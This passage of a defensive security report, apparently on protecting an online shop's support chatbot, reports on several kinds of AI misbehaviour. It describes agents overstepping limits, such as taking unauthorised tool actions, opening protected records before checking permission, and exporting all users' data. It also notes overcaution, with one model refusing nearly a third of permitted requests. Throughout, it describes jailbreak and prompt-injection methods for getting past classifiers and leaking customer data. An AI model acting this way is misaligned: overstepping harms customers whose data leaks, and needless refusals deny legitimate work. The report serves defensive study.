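An attacker can also target the classifier itself. A classifier built from a language model receives its instructions and the suspect message as one text, so it can mistake part of the message for instructions, just as the main model can. In *Jev as a judge*, Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026) tested Jev's ability to detect prompt injections and found that a message containing a fake classification policy could change its decisions. The same method got past a LangChain feature that uses such decisions to control risky tool calls.

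Most attackers don't need to know how the classifier works, because they can change a message, see whether it gets through, and try again. Researchers can't measure how well a defence withstands this trial and error with a fixed list of old attacks, so they use adaptive tests, in which the attacker adjusts the attack in response to the defence.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a language model as the attacker. The attacker writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a verdict on whether the attack succeeded, and revises the prompt up to ten times. If the defence blocks a reply, the attacker receives only a refusal. The attacker also needs an instruction to keep to its original goal, because otherwise its prompts tend to drift towards milder, harmless requests, which the target fulfils. A person seeking a refund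 is unlikely to drift in this way.

Rewriting a harmful request makes a model much more likely to answer it, even when the model is trained to refuse. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tested three small models on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which each model produced a fully harmful answer.

| Model | Plain request | Request rewritten by an attacking model | Rewritten, target told to infer the user's intent | Rewritten, target trained to infer the user's intent |
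|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0% | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0% | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 98% | 60% | 40% |

All three models would have scored perfectly on a test with plain requests. Inferring the user's intention, as many routing classifiers are also meant to do, helped much more when the researchers trained the model to do it, but the attacks still succeeded on a fifth to two fifths of the requests. Yeo and colleagues also tried separate classifiers and report that these gave limited protection and led to harmless requests being refused.

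The strongest evidence on separate classifiers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Against three detectors protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The same pattern appeared with other defences. Two methods of reminding a model which instructions to follow kept the success rate of fixed attacks as low as 1%, but an automated search that adapted to these methods succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people also got past every defence they faced.

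Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Fernhill therefore can't use their results to estimate how long a classifier would hold out against someone who spends an evening attacking it. Some researchers also give their attackers full knowledge, which an ordinary customer wouldn't have. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attackers with such knowledge can reduce the share of attacks that detectors catch to almost zero.

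A newer attack needs much less information. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, attacked the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against questions about biological weapons and similar misuse. The only feedback their program received was whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. By making small changes and keeping those that helped, it found text that got past both classifiers and also worked on questions not used in the search. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the method got 92% to 100% of test prompts past Anthropic's classifier on three Claude models, including Opus 4.6.

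### The cost of getting through

Davies and colleagues do not conclude that classifiers are useless. Their program needed about 660,000 queries to defeat Claude's classifier and 800,000 to defeat GPT-5's. The queries cost only $330 and $210, but the researchers had spent months developing the method. Many queries triggered flags, which would probably have got an ordinary account closed long before the attack was ready. Anthropic and OpenAI had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans.

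People without such a program find the task much harder. In Anthropic's public test of an earlier version of its classifiers, participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats for rewards of up to $15,000. Four of them got answers to all the forbidden questions, but only one found a single method that worked on every question.

Fernhill's classifier would probably be weaker than Anthropic's, but the shop also has less worth stealing. If each account could open three chats of 20 messages, an attacker would need 11,000 accounts to send 660,000 messages. Even without limits on accounts, that many messages would stand out among the shop's 100,000 conversations.

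This protection is weaker if the shop uses a classifier that anyone can download or rent. An attacker can then practise on a private copy, where Fernhill records no flags, and try only finished attacks on the shop's chatbot. Adding Fernhill's own categories and examples to the shop's classifier would make the private copy match it less closely, though some attacks would probably still work.

Repeated flags are much better evidence of an attack than a single one. In the earlier example with 500 attacks in 100,000 conversations, a flagged conversation had about a 19% chance of being an attack. If a second conversation with the same visitor is also flagged, and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that the visitor is an attacker rises to about 92%. The mistakes probably aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still high enough to justify having someone read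 both conversations.

Quarkslab's team made 130 failed attempts before its first leak. If the client had counted refusals for each visitor, it could have noticed the attack while the assistant was still refusing. That requires a log that staff can read, and companies using Guru's guardrails don't have one for blocked messages.

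## What protects customer data if the chatbot is persuaded?

An attacker who keeps trying may eventually get past Fernhill's classifier and talk the assistant into something it should have refused. The damage then depends on what the assistant can access. David C advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which anyone who persuades the model can use its tools directly. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. When Fernhill's assistant answers a stranger, it should be able to open only the orders that the stranger could open on the shop's website.

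An assistant with wider access can become a "confused deputy", the term Malwarebytes used for Meta's chatbot. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) attributes the problem to an agent using its own permissions when it should use the user's.

### One request, two lookups

Suppose a stranger logs in to their own Fernhill account, number 5120, and convinces the assistant that they are collecting a parcel for Mara, whose account number is 4471. The assistant agrees to look up Mara's orders. Whether the stranger gets her address depends on how Fernhill built the lookup.

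| | The model chooses the customer number | The server takes it from the session |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stranger persuade the model? | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call | Orders for customer 4471 | Orders, with no customer number |
| What the order system checks | That the request comes from the assistant | Which customer logged in to this session |
| Orders returned | Mara's | The stranger's own |

In the safer design, the server records the customer number at login and adds it to every lookup. The model has no field where it could enter a different number. If the stranger persuades it to reveal Mara's address, its reply may still promise to do so, but the lookup will return only the stranger's own address.

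Mara may have several orders, so the model sometimes needs to choose an order number. That is safe if the server searches for an order that matches both the number and the logged-in customer. If the stranger then gives the chatbot Mara's order number, the search finds nothing. The travel agent that Tenable built didn't check the customer, so it returned three customers' bookings.

Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* compares the two designs in an invented medical assistant. With a basic system prompt, a patient could get someone else's records by giving that person's patient number. A stricter prompt blocked this request, but the assistant still returned the records when the researchers hid instructions in a document. They then changed the lookup to use the patient number from the login session, and the same attack failed even with the basic prompt. The model was Claude 3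 Haiku, from 2024. A newer model might have ignored the hidden instructions, but the changed lookup protects the records whether or not the model ignores them.

Some commercial products support this design. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) explains how Salesforce's Agentforce emails a code to the customer, checks it, and stores the verified customer's ID. A developer can then force the booking tool to use that ID. Unverified visitors can ask about activities but can't manage bookings. Salesforce's *Add Variables and Filters to Topics and Actions* also tells developers to leave the setting "Allow LLM to use value" unchecked for the key behind the code.

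Session-bound authorisation protects customer data only if the customer was correctly authenticated first. According to Shipped Suite's *How does AI verifies customer identity*, the company's support agent automatically authenticates people who email or text it, using their address or phone number. If a forged address gets past the mail checks, as De Ceukelaire found at other companies, the server will return the victim's records to the attacker.

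### Tools that accept any value

Developers who use common agent toolkits have to add such checks themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the particular values in each call. They may check the format of those values, but an attacker's account number has the same format as anyone else's.

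This matters more for a shop that uses a cheaper model. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. These were attempts in a test environment, so they don't show how often real systems suffer losses.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary software between the model and its tools. It allows a call only if:

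- the operator's policy lists the tool
- restricted values, such as account numbers, are on a list of permitted ones
- any payment is a real number between zero and a set ceiling
- the request has a key that stops the same action from running twice, where the policy requires one

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why each call was refused and tried again. An earlier version had accepted "NaN" ("not a number") as a payment amount because the comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. Once a developer fixes a bug like this in ordinary software, rewording the request won't bring it back.

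A fixed list of permitted accounts suits a business that pays a few suppliers. Fernhill would instead have to build the list for each chat from the login session and the order record, and never from anything the model wrote. It would also need a cap on total refunds per order, because several small refunds could each stay under a limit on single payments.

Software can also hide a tool from the chatbot until the customer qualifies. In Salesforce's training exercise *Enforce Business Rules with Variables and Action Filters*, the tool for issuing credit is hidden from a resort's agent unless the customer has spent at least $25,000 and has not already received a credit. Customers can't get around these conditions by persuading the agent, but those who meet them can still lie about a ruined holiday to get a credit.

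### Can the model check permissions itself?

These outer checks would matter less if models were good at judging who may see what. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests this with 100 difficult business tasks, including 17 in which someone falsely claims authority over a customer's account or uses a similar pretext. Each task has two versions. The request is almost always identical in both, but a record in the company's systems makes it permissible in one and forbidden in the other. To pass, an agent must complete the permitted work and avoid any violation in the forbidden version.

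The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the time, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, but they made very different mistakes. Astra refused or put off 31.8% of permitted requests. Neon never carried out a forbidden action, but in 34.3% of the forbidden versions it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to, and then refused the request.

A test that examined only Neon's final answers would have missed this. At Fernhill, an early lookup would put Mara's address into the text the model is processing, and a later message might get the model to reveal it.

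Zhao and Lin chose many of the tasks because models had done badly on them, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday work. In a separate set, a short checklist of what to verify raised the success rate on tasks with protected records to at least 97% for all four models tested. Fernhill should include such a checklist in its system prompt. But the checklist is only text, so an attacker can try to argue the model out of following it. Zhao and Lin recommend using the model's judgement in addition to technical controls, not instead of them.

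### Limits on what the assistant can do and send

A session-bound lookup protects other customers' orders from a stranger in the chat. Other controls cover different routes, and each leaves something open.

| Control | Threat it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Session-bound lookup | A user asks for another customer's records | A user who has logged in as someone else |
| Least privilege | The model uses tools that its job doesn't require | Misuse of the tools it does need |
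| Confirmation outside the chat | The model changes an address or password without the owner's knowledge | A stolen mailbox, or an owner who approves without reading |
| Output filtering | Recognisable private data or code appears in a reply | Data in a paraphrase, a code or a yes-or-no answer |
| Limits on destinations | The model sends data to an attacker's address or website | A permitted destination that the attacker controls |
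| Logging | An attack continues unnoticed | The data lost before anyone reads the log |

Least privilege means giving each component only the access that its job requires. AppSec Labs' *The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API* describes a client's support chatbot that had far more access than that, because the model could write its own requests to the company's internal systems. When a tester asked for their own account details and a list of all users, the model called an administrator's function that exported everyone's data. Fernhill's assistant doesn't need an export function, so it shouldn't have access to one.

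Confirmation outside the chat protects Mara from instructions that reach the assistant during her own session. SC Media's *After the identity fix* gives the example of an agent that summarises a document containing hidden instructions, then changes a customer's email address and triggers a password reset. Every login is valid, so a session check finds nothing wrong. Fernhill could hold any change to Mara's email address until she approves it through a link sent to her old address. The approval page should show the new address exactly as the server received it, because a persuaded model might describe the change as something harmless.

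Output filtering can be quite exact when the server knows who has logged in. Software could search each reply for email addresses and phone numbers that belong to other customers, and remove any card numbers. After the raw JSON attack, El Yadini recommended filtering output, but a filter can't catch everything. If a stranger asks whether Mara lives on a certain street and the chatbot answers "yes", the reply reveals where she lives but contains no address for the filter to find.

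Data can also leave without appearing in the visible reply. If a chat window automatically loads a picture from a web address that the model wrote, the address can carry customer data to the attacker's server. Restricting which web addresses can be used blocks this. In 2025 the security company Noma found that text in a public enquiry form could make Salesforce's Agentforce leak customer records, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). Salesforce then limited its agents to a list of trusted web addresses. Such lists need maintenance, because an attacker can register a domain that has expired but is still trusted. Salesforce Ben reports that one trusted domain had expired.

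A list of web addresses also doesn't stop data from leaving by email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another flaw in Agentforce, in which text in a public form could make the agent email out records of potential customers. Microsoft's Copilot had a similar flaw that could make it send customer data to an attacker's address. Fernhill could allow its assistant to email order details only to the address already on the customer's account.

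David C suggests logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and watching for failed calls, because attackers usually have to refine their methods. A session-bound lookup makes failed calls more informative, because an honest customer may mistype an order number once but probably won't request twenty orders that belong to other people. The logs will also contain customer data, so they need the same protection as the orders.

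### Labels that follow the data

Sometimes an assistant legitimately needs more than one customer's data. Suppose Fernhill sends Mara's tent to a customer called Tom and Tom's stove to Mara. To sort this out, the assistant has to read both orders, but neither customer should get the other's address.

Information flow control is a way to enforce this. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, showing whose it is, and anything the model produces from that data inherits the labels. In this example, the rule for a text *t* made from sources *a* and *b* is:

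*L*(*t*) = *L*(*a*) ∪ *L*(*b*)

A summary of the two orders therefore has the label {Mara, Tom}. Before the summary leaves the system, software checks that everyone named in the label has authorised the recipient to see their data. Fernhill's staff may receive it, but Tom may not, even if he has convinced the model that Mara agreed. A cautious system gives the same label to everything the model writes after reading both orders, so it may also block harmless messages to Tom. To avoid that, it needs a way to tell when a message contains nothing private.

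*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) compared this approach with defences that rely on the model's own judgement. The paper studied personal agents, which handle someone's email and documents. In one scenario, an agent has access to a man's mental health diagnosis and his ex-wife tries to get it. One of the existing defences was a prompt that told the model to verify the sender's identity, ask the man for consent and wait for his answer.

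That prompt had leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items under earlier attacks. The researchers therefore designed attacks that don't look like requests for information, so that the model would not start the checks. None of these attacks used prompt injection.

| Attack | Leaked with the identity and consent prompt | Leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
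| Asks the agent to delete the false entries from a list, which leaves the true ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Asks for a one-word reply by email and the details on a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal, the researchers' own system, intercepts every attempt to write or share something, regardless of the model's reasoning. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is unknown, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with those records and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". This second model doesn't receive the conversation, so the attacker can't try to persuade it directly, but it can still make mistakes, especially when the text paraphrases a record. When Shim and colleagues replaced this check with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks.

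The full version of FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks that required no private information, compared with 44.7% for the identity and consent prompt and 75.9% for a simpler prompt, the highest rate. In a test where the owner of private data would agree to share it if asked, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompts, partly because its agent asked for consent less often. It also raised the cost of each run from 9.2 to 10.9 cents and took 37% longer than an agent with no defence.

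These percentages don't apply to a shop, because a personal agent constantly has to decide whether to tell other people about its owner, while most of Fernhill's customers want information about themselves. FlowSeal always allows messages to the owner of the data, so a similar system would let Mara see her own order without a content check. In most support chats, a session-bound lookup would also keep other customers' data away from the model, so labels would rarely be needed. They would help in cases like the swapped parcels, or when Mara's partner asks about her delivery.

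But the weakness the attacks exposed is relevant to any chatbot. A model can carry out identity checks perfectly and still leak data if it doesn't recognise when a request requires one. For example, a stranger might ask Fernhill's assistant to "correct" a delivery form that lists several possible addresses for Mara, which could lead it to reveal the real one.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, another system for personal assistants. It labels individual items such as a date of birth, asks the user before sending one to a new recipient, and records both the answer and what it has disclosed. If an airline has received the user's passport number, GAAP treats the airline's later messages as possibly containing it. GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in the researchers' tests and reduced task success by up to 10%.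 A shop couldn't copy the permission step unchanged, because the person in the chat may be the attacker. The shop would have to ask the customer who owns the data.

### A malicious customer in the MATRA analysis

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating which controls reduce a company's risk most, and applies it to an invented online booking business. The business's only developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to answer customers' emails. The agent can also run commands and query the live customer database.

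In one scenario, a customer with little technical skill sends an email whose attachment contains hidden instructions. To steal other customers' records, the attacker must succeed at two things: manipulating the model and getting the data out. For each, the analysts rate every available route as low, moderate or high in likelihood and keep the highest rating, since an attacker will take the easiest route. The theft needs both to succeed, so its overall likelihood is the lower of the two:

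likelihood = min(easiest way to manipulate the model, easiest way to get data out)

The analysts then combine this with the harm to the business, which they rate as high, to give a score from 1 to 9.

| Controls | Manipulating the model | Getting data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Default setup | High | High | 9, very high |
| Commands run in a sandbox without network access | High | High | 9, very high |
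| Limited email recipients and cleaned output | High | Low | 3, moderate |

The sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, blocked one way for data to leave but didn't change the score, because the agent's email and chat tools ran outside it. The score fell only when the analysts added a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removed web addresses containing hidden data. The likelihood of the model being manipulated stayed high throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

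The lower score may be too optimistic for customer support. A support agent has to reply to the person who wrote in, who in this scenario is the attacker. If the list of permitted recipients includes every customer with an open case, the agent could put the stolen records in its reply. Limiting each lookup to the verified sender's own records would prevent this.

The scores come from experts' judgement rather than measured attacks. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that considering only the easiest route may understate the risk when there are several moderately easy ones. The analysis is more useful for showing why a control fails than for predicting how often thefts will occur.

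It also covers an accident with no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, but the agent's database command leaves out the word "unpaid" and cancels paid bookings too. Giving the agent read-only access to the database reduces this risk from 6 to 3, but wouldn't stop the theft, since a thief only needs to read the data.

### Did the model refuse, or did something stop it?

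A shop can't tell from a single attack success rate which of its defences worked. Suppose two chatbots each leak data in 10 of 1,000 test attacks. The first has no control outside the model, which refused the other 990 attacks. In the second, the model refused 600 and the order system blocked 390. If someone finds a wording that persuades both models every time, the first chatbot will leak every time, but the second's order system may still block most of the attempts.

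Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separates these outcomes by recording everything that passes between an agent and its model. In 900 attacks that one AI agent sent to another, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of attacks |
|---|---:|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack but stopped by itself | 13.8% |
| The model carried out the attack but an outer control blocked it | 9.1% |
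| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

The outer controls could act only when the model went through with an attack. They stopped 82 of those 325 attacks, or about 25%. That rate is a better measure of how much they protect once the model has given in than the share of all attacks they stopped, which was 9.1%. These figures are weak evidence about customer service, where the attacks and controls are different.

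A shop can also test its outer controls without persuading the model. Mellafe Zuvic wrote out the harmful tool call in advance and sent it through LangChain with and without ScopeGate. Fernhill could do the same by requesting Mara's order from another customer's session. If the server returns the order, the shop has found a serious flaw, however well the model behaves in tests. The test should record which data the assistant reads as well as what it tells the user, or it will miss the kind of early lookup that Zhao and Lin found.

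### Customers who can't log in

Strict controls can make a chatbot less useful, though customers who have logged in may lose little. Mara gets her own orders as quickly as before, and Fernhill can use a more lenient classifier because a strange message puts less at risk. The controls cause more difficulty when someone has a good reason to act for another person. If Mara is in hospital and her partner needs to return the tent, a session-bound lookup won't give him access to her order unless she has authorised him on her account.

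Account recovery is harder still, because the customer has no session to bind anything to. A strict system can lock out the real owner for good. IDPro, a professional association for digital identity, gives the example of Reddit, where someone who loses their password, their backup codes and the devices that confirm their login loses the account. A company that accepts weaker evidence will help more of these people recover their accounts, but will also let in more thieves.

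In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover access to government systems, NIST accepts that account recovery will be less convenient than an ordinary login and may involve a long wait. One method it allows is sending a recovery code to an address the user verified earlier. Meta's planned fix to its email check would enforce much the same rule. NIST also requires the service to notify the owner at their other stored addresses. If the only electronic address is the one that received the code, the service must send the notice by post as well. A thief who controls Mara's email account could still get the code, but a letter would give her a chance to object.

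A shop can often help a customer without restoring access to the whole account. Shipped Suite's agent lets a customer who is not logged in verify a single order without opening the rest of the account. If Mara has lost both her password and her old mailbox, Fernhill could accept photographs of the broken pole, have a member of staff check the order, and refund the card used to buy the tent. The assistant wouldn't need to reveal her address or change her email, and the refund would go to Mara even if an impersonator had requested it.
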